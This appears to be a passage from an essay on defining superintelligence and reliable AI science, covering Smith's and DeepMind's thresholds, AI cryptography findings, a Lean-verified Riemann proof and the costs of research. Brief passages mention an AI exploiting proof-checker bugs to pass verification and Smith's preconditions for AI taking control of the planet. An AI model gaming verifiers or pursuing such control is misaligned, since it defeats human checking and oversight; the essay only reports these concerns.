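The economics writer Noah Smith thinks AI has already crossed the decisive threshold. According to his *Superintelligence is already here, today* (2026), computers could calculate and remember far better than people long before anyone called them intelligent, but they couldn't use language, work with loose concepts or recognize patterns well. Language models added these abilities at roughly the human level, which was enough to apply the older ones to almost any subject. Unlike any human, a model can read the literature of a whole field in minutes, has expert knowledge of many fields at once, and never needs to sleep.

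Smith agrees that AI's abilities are jagged but says people's are too. Chimpanzees have better working memory than people, and Smith's rabbit has sharper hearing, but nobody concludes from this that humans aren't truly intelligent.

The examples come mostly from mathematics. Paul Erdős left more than a thousand conjectures, and by the time Smith wrote, AI tools had helped mark about 100 of them as solved within a few months. Most of that help was better literature search, but in at least two cases a model found an original proof with little human input. The mathematician Terence Tao described the method as trying twenty known techniques on a thousand problems and collecting whatever solutions result.

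Speed and breadth can substitute for brilliance in work like this. Trying 20 techniques on each of 1,000 problems takes 20,000 attempts, and if one in 200 succeeds, that solves 100 problems. A person who made 50 equally good attempts a year would need four years to solve one. But if a problem requires a technique that nobody has thought of, every attempt with existing techniques will fail. Smith judged AI to be about as good at pure scientific reasoning as a fairly smart human, and expected it to become superhuman in mathematics soon. The Aaronson–Ambainis proof suggests that this prediction was a good one.

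DeepMind's definition of superintelligence seems to exclude Smith's examples because it requires a system to beat large groups of experts at virtually everything. Genewein and colleagues also rule out AlphaFold and AlphaGo by name for being superhuman in a single domain, but that objection doesn't apply to a model that can discuss law, write software and prove theorems. They list nearly the same advantages as Smith, including speed, working memory and the ability to make perfect copies, and expect them to grow with computing power, but they don't treat these advantages as enough for superintelligence.

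Smith and DeepMind therefore disagree about how to score ability. Smith lets an enormous lead in speed and memory make up for ordinary judgement, as an average does, while DeepMind's "virtually all" is closer to a minimum. Smith's own argument shows that neither rule suits every purpose. Smith thinks the present mix of abilities is good enough to push science forward, but that to take control of the planet, AI would still need permanent autonomy and long-term memory, highly capable robots, and an AI supply chain that runs without people. AI is weak in most of these areas, so the most extreme consequence Smith discusses depends on filling those gaps.

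### Thresholds that name one decisive ability

Another approach defines the threshold by a specific ability instead of generality. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence covers virtually all domains, and *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) argues for a separate version that covers only cybersecurity. Other proposals name an ability that would affect every field.

Karnofsky's *Forecasting Transformative AI, Part 1* (2021) introduced PASTA, a Process for Automating Scientific and Technological Advancement. PASTA is AI, whether one system or many, that can do essentially everything people now do to advance science and technology. Karnofsky wanted to avoid the "baggage" of the AGI debate and thought something narrower than AGI would be plenty to make this century the most important in history.

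PASTA is meant to predict an explosion in the rate of discovery. The number of human minds currently limits that rate, because new ideas don't lead to many more people who can have further ideas. PASTA systems could copy themselves and find cheaper ways to make more PASTA systems, which would have more ideas and repeat the cycle.

The prediction depends heavily on AI doing *all* of the work. Suppose AI takes over a share *f* of the time that a research project needs and does that part *k* times as fast, while people do the rest at their usual speed. If the steps have to follow one another, the project speeds up by a factor of

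1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 |
| 100% | 10 | 1,000 |

If an AI works a thousand times as fast as a person but leaves a tenth of the work to people, research becomes less than ten times as fast. Most of the explosion in research speed comes from automating the last few per cent of the work. Karnofsky's definition of PASTA requires automating "essentially" all of the work and doesn't specify how large the speed-up must be, so two people could agree that PASTA had arrived and still expect very different rates of progress in the decades that follow.

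In 2023, Rob Bensinger of MIRI proposed a similar-sounding threshold, "STEM-level AGI", meaning an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences as well as people do, even if it hasn't yet studied a particular one. Bensinger uses science to specify how much generality he means, whereas Karnofsky names scientific work to avoid requiring generality. Human brains evolved without any pressure to do astrophysics, so whatever lets them do it must be quite general, and Bensinger expected a STEM-level AGI to be good at other things as well. He used the term in an argument that such systems would soon far surpass humans and could cause human extinction.

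In their safety frameworks, companies use a still narrower ability, automated AI research, to decide when to add safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its "critical" level for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign would be an agent that outperforms human research scientists, and another would be new generations of models arriving five times as fast as in 2024 for several months. Anthropic's policy at that time included a lower threshold, an AI that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company.

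This threshold is meant to predict how fast AI itself will improve. Genewein and colleagues explain why full automation could matter so much. In ordinary exponential growth, capability *A* rises at a constant rate *r*, so d*A*/d*t* = *rA*. If more capable AI also speeds up the research that improves it, the rate itself rises with *A*. In the simplest case, d*A*/d*t* = *rA*², which gives

*A*(*t*) = *A*₀ / (1 − *rA*₀*t*)

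Starting from *A*₀ = 1 with *r* = 0.5 a year, exponential growth reaches 2.6 after 1.9 years, while the second formula reaches 20 and goes to infinity at two years. No physical process reaches infinity, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and diminishing returns to slow growth at some unknown point. They also note that AI can help improve itself long before full automation, for instance by producing training data, so self-improvement has plausibly already begun in a weaker form than the threshold marks.

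Thresholds for single abilities have already had practical effects. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity and that only trusted testers would get its strongest abilities in that area at first. That announcement restricted how people could use the model, whereas Brockman's welcome to the AGI era two days later created no obligations.

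### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

The clearest test of the claim so far comes from codebreaking. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that the company's researchers found with the model Claude Mythos Preview. One attack targets HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other targets a simplified version of AES, the most widely used block cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use.

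In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. The companies said that there was no immediate threat to the public and that the newer post-quantum standards use different mathematics and don't share the flaws. They are keeping their methods secret. They also plan to move to the new standards themselves in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

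The US government had already acted by then, after private warnings reported by Sabin (2026) in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA) published a joint statement with two other federal bodies. The agencies wrote that the latest models can solve some of the hardest open problems in mathematics, and in the next sentence turned to the implications for digital security. The statement includes no test of whether the models are general. On the same day, the NSA told the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to quantum-resistant encryption, according to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*. Waiting is risky even if nobody can exploit the flaws yet. The NSA said that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now to decrypt it later, according to Associated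 Press' *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

The government's statement calls the models "Super Intelligence", but the label doesn't show that they crossed a threshold. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, explains that an executive order in September told federal agencies to use the term in place of "artificial intelligence". The order defines it as whatever US law already counts as artificial intelligence, which includes any machine-based system, such as a spam filter, that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals people have set. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that Congress would reserve the phrase for models at or near "the high bar of super intelligence".

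This is good evidence for part of the claim. Officials and companies changed expensive plans because of what AI could do in one field. Knowing whether the AI counted as AGI would not have helped them decide.

This case is weaker evidence that superhuman ability is the right threshold. The NSA would presumably have reacted much the same way if a lone mathematician had brought it the same weaknesses. AI makes the news worse mainly because other developers may soon have models that can repeat the discovery, and the companies point out that not all of these developers are American. The companies also haven't disclosed how much of the work their researchers did, so outsiders can't tell whether the models surpassed the best human codebreakers or helped them.

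Generality may also have contributed to the discoveries. The July attacks came from Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that is very good at cryptography but can also write essays and debug websites. It was not built specifically for codebreaking, the way AlphaFold was built for predicting protein structures.

### Why top-level science may require a general system

Much of the best research, unlike codebreaking, begins without a clear definition of success. A biologist who wants to know why a drug fails in some patients has to decide whether the question is worth two years of work, plan the experiments, use laboratory equipment and software, notice when a surprising result comes from a contaminated sample, and persuade hospitals to share their records. People also need these abilities to run a building site or a newspaper, so an AI that had all of them at a high level could do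 much besides science. Researchers at Epoch AI go further and argue that automating researchers implies automating most jobs.

People who play down generality often describe systems with broad abilities. Karnofsky imagines AIs that write papers, others that judge whether the papers are original and correct, and "manager" AIs that assign the work. Some would learn science from textbooks and brainstorm as a human does. Goldfeder and colleagues want systems that build an internal model of the world and use it to plan. Even a single field can require breadth. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* describes a field whose disciplines, sectors and constraints combine in more ways than any person could cover. It also keeps people in charge, guiding the superhuman AI.

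Breadth of knowledge can lead to discoveries. A reader of Smith's article gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. Andrew Wiles proved the theorem, but he relied on an observation by Gerhard Frey that connected it to the theory of elliptic curves, a distant part of mathematics. Most mathematicians know only their own small area well and would be unlikely to notice such a connection. If AI's greatest strength in science is that it covers every field at once, its superhuman results are partly a product of its generality.

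One weak ability can also spoil a project that depends on several. Suppose a research project needs five abilities and fails if any one of them fails. A system that succeeds 99% of the time at four of them and 30% of the time at the fifth, judging which results matter, will complete only about 29% of its projects if the failures are independent. Making it superhuman at the first four would raise that to 30% at most.

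At present, people often supply the missing judgement. Smith quotes a summary of a Google paper in which humans still choose the problems, check every proof and decide what is new. Some results are easy to check. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the code for an attack like the one on HAWK and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result, such as a faster attack on AES, is harder to confirm. A proof-checking program can verify that a proof establishes the theorem as written, but a human expert often has to confirm that the written theorem means what everyone thinks it means. *ASI-Bench* (2026), a set of tasks built from research problems, is meant to show where models still need human guidance about method.

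This dependence on people is shrinking. Judgement about what to try next was once the standard example of what AI lacked, but Claude Opus 5.5 has since chosen experiments more efficiently than human experts in TasteVal, a test based on AI research tasks. Mathematics also counts against the strongest form of the opposing case, because AI has settled famous mathematical problems while still falling short of an ordinary employee at office work. But mathematics needs no laboratory and little collaboration. The opposing case is much stronger for biology or engineering, where experiments go wrong in ways that nobody wrote down in advance.

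Even there, it shows at most that reliable top-level science requires a broad group of abilities, many of them useful elsewhere. It doesn't show that a scientist has to be good at everything. The ten-ability test by Hendrycks and colleagues covers both long-term memory and a sense of rhythm, for example, and a two-year research project clearly needs the memory but not the rhythm.

### A cause or a condition

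A definition doesn't have to mention generality, even if the opposing case is right that only fairly general systems can do top-level science reliably. That claim is about what causes the ability, and a definition can specify the ability alone. Similarly, any aircraft that can cross the Atlantic without refuelling has large fuel tanks, but a contract for one only has to specify the crossing. An engineer who found a way to do it with small tanks would still have met the contract.

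A threshold for scientific work can specify the work without specifying how general the system must be. If the work requires generality, every system that passes will be general, and a separate generality requirement will exclude nothing. If it doesn't, the requirement will exclude systems that would have the predicted consequences anyway. For example, a system might do research as well as the best chemists but be unable to follow a conversation about football. A definition that required human-level ability at everything would place this system below the threshold even while its discoveries were changing the chemical industry.

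Generality belongs in the definition when the consequence being predicted depends on breadth. Predicting when most office workers will face competition from AI requires knowing how well AI can do most office work, and superhuman ability in chemistry is very little evidence of that. Smith's takeover scenario also depends on breadth, because AI would have to manage without people in robotics and manufacturing as well as in thought.

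Generality is still useful for forecasting as a cause of superhuman ability. If long-term memory and planning limit what AI can do in biology, progress on those abilities will give early warning of an AI biologist, so tests of breadth are worth running. Generality also affects what developers can do about the risks. If superhuman codebreaking comes only with broad mathematical skill, a company can't easily build a model with the skill but not the codebreaking, so it has to restrict what users may ask of the model. Anthropic and OpenAI are now adding safeguards to stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography.

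Nobody has yet measured how much breadth superhuman science needs. A direct experiment would give the same training budget to a specialist model and a generalist model and compare their results on new research problems in the specialist's field. If the generalist won in biology as well as in mathematics, the case for generality would be much stronger. The experiment would need an agreed way to judge the quality of the research.

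## What counts as reliable top-level scientific work

Judging research is harder than marking an exam, because a result can be correct without mattering to anyone. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) points out that anyone can chain a few well-known facts into a new one. Finding a result that other researchers consider important is harder, and they often disagree about which results are important.

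A system does reliable top-level work if it matches the best scientists in the field at a high rate without needing a human to rescue it. To measure that rate, evaluators must choose the problems in advance and count both failures and successes.

### Five stages of research

Work on a single question goes through several stages, and a system can be superb at one of them and poor at the next.

| Stage | What the system has to do | A possible measure |
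|---|---|---|
| Choosing a problem | Pick a question whose answer would matter | Experts' ranking of the questions some years later |
| Forming an idea | Find an approach that might answer it | Share of approaches that work and are new |
| Carrying out the work | Write the proof or run the experiment | Share of agreed plans it completes without help |
| Checking | Tell right results from wrong ones | Error rates on a mixture of sound and faulty results |
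| Explaining | Give other people an account they can use | Whether readers can then solve related problems |

In mathematics, AI systems have formed original ideas, carried them out and helped to check them. They can design good experiments in AI research when people set the problem, and they have done parts of the work in biology laboratories. There is much less evidence that they can choose problems or explain results. In their survey *Autonomous scientific discovery*, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect people to remain central to framing the problems.

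*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well AI models choose what to research. It gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of the field but fell far behind on concrete approaches. Another test, Anthropic's TASTE, uses 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and treats experienced researchers' preferences as the right answers. People don't fully agree on such choices either, and Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the test's answers 77% of the time.

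Both tests score models on how well they agree with people, so a model with better judgement than the researchers would also lose marks where it disagreed with them. It would be fairer to judge models by which questions turned out to matter, but finding that out takes years.

### The arithmetic of reliability

Suppose an attempt at a problem costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and the chance of success is *p*. If the check is perfect and the attempts are independent, it takes 1/*p* attempts on average to get a correct result. The average cost of a correct result is therefore

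(*c* + *v*) / *p*

If an attempt costs $90, checking it costs $10 and one attempt in ten succeeds, a correct result costs $1,000 on average. A system that usually fails can still be a dependable source of results if the user can afford the failures and recognise them.

An average value of *p* can mislead, though. If *p* is 0.2 on half the problems and zero on the other half, the average is 0.1. The user pays $500 for each answer in the first half but gets no answers to the rest, however much they spend.

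Real checks make mistakes. Let *s* be the share of correct results that a check passes and *f* the share of wrong results that it passes. The share of accepted results that are correct is then

*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

At *p* = 0.1, 1,000 attempts produce 100 correct results and 900 wrong ones. A check that passes 95% of correct results and 5% of wrong ones accepts 95 correct results and 45 wrong ones, so only about 68% of the results it accepts are correct. The table compares this check with a nearly perfect one that also passes 95% of correct results.

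| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Accepted results that are correct, if 5% of wrong ones pass | If 1 in 10,000 wrong ones pass |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.99% |
| 10% | 68% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 16% | 99% |

As problems get harder, a larger share of attempted answers are wrong, so a larger share of those that pass an ordinary check are wrong too. A referee who is good enough for routine papers may therefore be of little use for judging hundreds of attempts at a famous problem. Requiring answers to pass a second check with the same error rates would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 68% to about 98%, but only if the two checks make their mistakes independently, and two referees who learned from the same textbook may miss the same error.

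Checking matters even more in long projects. If a project has 100 steps that all have to be right, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the project 37% of the time, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time completes it 90% of the time. The first system can match the second without getting better at the steps if a check catches nine out of ten wrong steps and the system retries them, because about 99.9% of the steps it keeps are then right.

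### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics has better ways to check results than any other science. Zitnik (2026) points out in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can often verify a candidate solution in mathematics at negligible cost as soon as an AI produces it, whereas a biomedical test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Quick verification lets a system make thousands of attempts, keep the few that work and correct a long argument as it goes. For this reason, RAND suggested in 2025 that pure mathematics might be the easiest field for AI to make discoveries in.

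The main tool is Lean, a programming language in which every step of a proof is explicit. A small program called the kernel accepts or rejects each step. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that nobody has had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one have been retracted. This fits the right-hand column of the table, but he also warns that a sufficiently motivated AI could exploit Lean's remaining flaws.

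Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that powerful AI models became very good at finding bugs, and that a short spike of them turned up in the Lean kernel and other proof checkers in 2026. Breitner hasn't seen an AI agent try to exploit one unless asked to. Lean's developers responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, so that a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others, and there are now 36. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof of its own soundness.

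A sound check can also verify something other than the written argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on using AI to translate written proofs into Lean. They showed that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. In this case, Lean confirms the theorem but not the written proof.

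### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics and concerns how prime numbers are distributed. Aaronson explains it by pretending that each whole number *x* is prime with probability 1/ln(*x*), independently of the others, which gives an estimate of the number of primes up to *n*. The hypothesis then amounts to the claim that the true number never differs from this estimate by much more than √*n*. Up to a million, for example, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true number is 78,498, a difference of about 130, which is well below the √*n* of 1,000.

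On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, the proof has about 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language.

A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), the volunteers who maintain Lean's shared library of mathematics certified the proof. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same output. Two separate programs confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the library's own statement of the hypothesis, which number theorists had already vetted. Several proof checkers, including Con-leche, accepted the whole argument. Different people had written these checkers in different programming languages. The checkers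 used an inert copy of the proof so that any malicious code in the original could not affect them.

These steps answer four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had posted eight days earlier for anyone checking an AI-written proof. Two of them concern the code, which has to compile and must not exploit a bug in the kernel. The other two concern the theorem: the code has to prove the one stated in Lean, and that statement has to mean the same as the original conjecture in ordinary mathematical language.

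However, nobody can easily follow the proof. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the code and a short note. Experts could not understand the note's outline, and one told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed three AI-assisted results from that day, from most to least "digested". A result on the Euler equations, which describe an idealised fluid, came first because people can read its proof. A new Navier–Stokes proof came second because it has a clear strategy but still needs a properly written version. The proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis came last.

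A readable proof can be wrong. On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

### What Alpöge contributed

Reliability in the strict sense excludes successes that depend on human rescue, so it matters how much Alpöge did. In October OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results, most of which came from a single prompt. Alpöge worked with Claude for months, and Quanta Magazine judged that this result, unlike other recent ones, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model. By his own account, he had in mind a way to combine two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he steered Claude towards the right full-scale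 version. Claude then went far beyond the mathematics he had mastered.

Alpöge chose the problem, he and Claude both contributed ideas, Claude did most of the technical work, and other people's software did the final checking. Choosing a promising route took special taste, but choosing the problem didn't, since every mathematician knew it was important.

The proof is strong evidence of what an expert and a model can achieve together, but weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone or with a different partner. To find out, researchers could run the same model on the problem without Alpöge's hints, and then with hints from several other number theorists.

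Mathematicians have run into the same difficulty over authorship. David Holmes, who helped write a declaration on AI that thousands of them have signed, told Quanta Magazine that an author used to be the person who had the idea, wrote the text, took responsibility for mistakes and could answer questions about the work. An AI can now fill some of these roles but not others. Hexagon, a new server for mathematical preprints, requires contributors to disclose how much of the text an AI wrote and how much of it they understand themselves.

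### Correct but not understood

De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof should be something people can understand and share. Someone who follows an ordinary proof has a reason to believe the theorem without taking anyone else's word for it. De Toffoli and Duede admit that mathematicians often trust results from outside their own areas, but each mathematician could in principle check those results.

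One reply is that anyone with a large enough computer can check Alpöge's proof too. Running the checkers yourself gives you better grounds for believing the theorem than most mathematicians have for the results they borrow. But it doesn't explain why the theorem is true, which was much of what people wanted to know. Mathematicians had already assumed for decades that the hypothesis was correct. In a March interview that Williams quotes, Tao said that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new connection between distant areas.

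An opaque solution could even do harm. Before OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Tao (2026) worried that a mainly AI-generated solution might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. The answer itself would have little effect on weather forecasting, because engineers and scientists already know from experience how well their fluid simulations work.

Another AI proof established a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Human experts have since explained that proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Aaronson says the weaker form already has most of the full version's implications for number theory. If he is right, mathematicians still stand to gain mainly ideas from Alpöge's proof.

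The Riemann proof's solution meets the standard of the best human mathematicians, none of whom had managed it in 167 years, but its explanation doesn't yet meet the standard of an ordinary journal article. A definition should grade the solution and the explanation separately, because they have different consequences. Correctness is enough for codebreaking, since an attack on a cipher works whether or not anybody understands it. In mathematics, much of the benefit arrives only when other people can use the ideas. Aaronson expects human mathematicians to need years to reconstruct the ideas in this proof. If an AI reconstructs them sooner, and readers of its account go on to prove something new, it will have shown that it can do the last stage as well.

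### TasteVal

AI research has no equivalent of Lean, which checks mathematical proofs, but its experiments are often faster than laboratory ones because training a model and measuring its score can take hours instead of months. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) takes advantage of this speed to test how well AI systems decide which experiment to run next and what to conclude from it.

The eight new tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data for a language model and protecting a model against hostile prompts. In each task, a "Researcher" (a person or a model) describes an experiment in words. A separate AI agent, the "Coder", programs it, runs it on a single H100 chip and reports the result. The Researcher then keeps proposing experiments until 40 hours of chip time have been used or five days have passed. Every Researcher works with the same Coder, so programming skill has little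 effect on the comparison.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task without AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best attempt set the standard. A model's "compute multiplier" is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the chip time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours of chip time and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

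Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results vary greatly between tasks. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

This is a lead in efficiency and doesn't mean that the model's final results were 2.3 times as good. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but the quality of their final results relative to the experts' has doubled only about every 15 months.

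The design leaves out choosing a problem, and it gives the Researcher a quick, trustworthy score to aim at, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four of the tasks, the multiplier of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts never tried this version and might have slowed down too. With only four tasks, the drop could also be due to chance.

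TasteVal also shows little about original ideas. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 AI submissions by novelty, and none contained a component missing from the published literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip isn't enough for either experts or AIs to produce that kind of idea.

The experts were still better at checking whether results held up. The strongest of them first measured how much a score varied when they repeated the same training run, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment for this purpose.

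It is also unclear how close the standard is to top-level work. The experts were experienced professionals, but the leading researcher on a task's subject might do much better than the best of about three attempts.

### Evidence from the laboratory

In biology, checking usually means doing an experiment, so *v* is large. In one project this year, Claude produced 318,000 protein designs in 64 hours, according to *AI Scientists「终极大考」，全球首个真实湿实验的Physical AI Verifier来了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. After screening, a laboratory tested 211 of the designs, and 17 met the standard for binding that the project had set beforehand.

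That is a success rate of 8% per laboratory test. If each test cost $500 (an invented figure), each success would cost about $6,200 in tests. Testing all 318,000 designs would have cost $159 million, so a cheap preliminary check is essential even if it makes many mistakes. The 8% applies only to designs that passed the screening, and nobody knows how many of the others would have worked.

A protein that binds well is a useful starting point for a drug, but many such proteins never become drugs. The project also began with a clear goal and test of success, as a problem in mathematics does. Its 8% hit rate is weak evidence of how often an AI could explain why a drug fails in some patients.

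A system at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden covers more of the stages. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes how researchers there added language models and automated reasoning to Eve, a robot designed for drug discovery. The new system identifies questions about brewer's yeast, recommends experiments and interprets the results, and it has made new discoveries with minimal human intervention. Yeast is cheap, grows fast and has been a standard laboratory organism for decades, so it is one of the easier organisms to use for automating the cycle of forming and testing ideas.

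Zitnik confirms that laboratories have verified findings from several AI scientists, but describes the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as "still often anecdotal". People also do more of the work than the word "autonomous" suggests. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes laboratories where machines run around the clock and people step in when something goes wrong. A reliability figure should count each repair as a rescue.

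Reading results is a separate skill in scientific work, and a misread result can lead to a wrong conclusion even when the idea and the experiment were both good. In November OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, a set of 100 tasks compiled from real experiments with the biotechnology company Ligo. DeepTech深科技's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) explains that the tasks give an AI the images and instrument readings that laboratory workers handle every day, such as photographs of bacterial colonies.

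### What would reveal the success rate

The protein project's 8% can't be compared with a success rate for mathematics, because published proofs are selected successes. The 377 results from OpenAI's models in October would mean a success rate of 38% if the models tried 1,000 problems, but 0.4% if they tried 100,000. The Riemann proof is a single success, and it doesn't show how many other hard problems Claude attempted without making progress. TasteVal avoids this selection by running each model six times on each task, but its multiplier is an average and doesn't show how often a run beats the expert.

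Expert opinion is a poor substitute for data. According to Williams, Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Forecasters with strong records gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium Prize problem, such as the Riemann hypothesis, by the end of 2026.

To measure *p*, a company could publish a list of problems before it starts work on them. It would then have to report every attempt, including abandoned ones, along with its cost and any human help. Independent experts could grade the results without knowing whether a person or an AI had produced them, and leading scientists could work on some of the same problems for comparison. To measure the error rate of the checking, the organisers could include results they know are wrong, without telling the checkers.

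To show with 95% confidence that its success rate is at least 99%, a system has to solve about 300 problems out of 300. Mathematics doesn't have 300 open problems of the Riemann hypothesis's stature, and few funders would pay for 300 multi-year biology projects to test an AI. A success rate of at least 80% is a more realistic target for work at the very top, because 14 successes out of 14 would support it with the same confidence.

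Where results can be checked as reliably as Lean checks proofs, a user may not need a system that usually succeeds. A system that solved one major problem in ten would be reliable enough for anyone who could pay for about ten attempts per solution. In biology, a system with the same success rate would send nine failed ideas to the laboratory for every one that worked.

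## What a reliable AI scientist would be worth, and whether any price is justified

Whether paying for ten attempts per solution makes sense depends on what a solution is worth. A few results, such as a cure for cancer, would justify almost any price, and some people in the AI industry talk as if every great discovery would. Most research doesn't justify unlimited spending, because somebody else would often find the same result a few years later, and whoever pays for it usually receives only a small part of the benefit.

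### Who says that any price is justified

The best-known remark comes from Sam Altman, who said in a talk at Stanford University that he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, "as long as we can figure out a way to pay the bills" (Hetzner, 2024). The Fortune article reporting the talk, *OpenAI’s Sam Altman doesn’t care how much AGI will cost*, concludes in its own words that Altman believes "any cost is justified", and its headline calls some breakthroughs "priceless".

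Altman was also talking about the cost of building AGI, which is a poor guide to what a customer should pay for a particular piece of research. A company pays to develop a model whether people then use it to cure diseases or to write birthday cards. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training leading models grows 3.5-fold each year. At that rate, a $500 million budget would reach $50 billion in less than four years.

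Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, raised a more relevant question in September 2024. Defending models that think for longer and therefore cost more per answer, he asked what people would pay for a new cancer drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The answer can differ for each result because it depends on what that result is worth.

Taken literally, "any price" means that no sum is too large. That is false for any buyer with a limited budget, since a health ministry that spent all its money on one cure would have to close its hospitals. The phrase can also mean that buyers would gain even if they paid far more than anyone now charges for AI work, or just that the results are worth more than they will cost to produce. Whether either of these claims is true depends on how much the results are worth compared with their price or production cost.

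### A ceiling on the price

Suppose a new drug would bring people $5 billion of benefits every year, indefinitely. Economists use a discount rate, *r*, to count future benefits for less than present ones. At a rate of 5% a year, the total value of the benefits, *V*, is $5 billion divided by 0.05, or $100 billion, on the day the drug arrives.

An AI that discovers the drug doesn't deserve credit for all $100 billion if human researchers would have found it ten years later. It has added ten years of benefits. A result worth *V* that arrives in *T* years is worth *V*e^(−*rT*) today, so getting it now instead adds

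*V*(1 − e^(−*rT*))

which is about $39 billion for a ten-year gain. If the AI has only an even chance of finding the drug, its probability of success, *q*, is 0.5, and the expected gain to society is about $20 billion.

The company that pays for the AI's work gets only part of this, because patients, insurers and rival companies benefit too. Let *a* be the share that the buyer captures. If *a* is 2.2%, the buyer gains about $430 million. The buyer also has to pay for clinical trials and production, at an expected cost of *C*. The most it should pay for the AI's work is therefore

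*aqV*(1 − e^(−*rT*)) − *C*

If *C* is $300 million, the ceiling is about $130 million. If *C* is $500 million, the company should turn the project down even if the AI is free, although the project would leave society more than $19 billion better off.

The time gained has a very large effect. The table keeps the other numbers the same and leaves out *C*.

| Time gained | Gain to society | Gain to a buyer who captures 2.2% |
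|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $210 million | $4.6 million |
| 1 year | $2.4 billion | $54 million |
| 10 years | $20 billion | $430 million |
| 50 years | $46 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Nobody else would ever find it | $50 billion | $1.1 billion |

Nobody can observe *T*, because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Tao's guess of 2050 for the Riemann hypothesis would make *T* more than 20 years, but if another company's model would have found a proof a few months later, *T* would be only those few months. The most that a buyer should pay for any single result therefore falls as reliable AI scientists become common. The only company with such a system might gain ten years on human researchers, but once several companies have one, each may gain only weeks on the others.

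### What research is worth to everyone

The $100 billion is an invented figure, but economists have tried to estimate the real value of research. Jones and Summers (2020), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that a country stops all research and development for one year and then resumes exactly the same projects. It saves a year's research budget. In return, it reaches every later level of productivity a year late, so its income is permanently lower by one year's growth. The benefit of research per dollar spent is then

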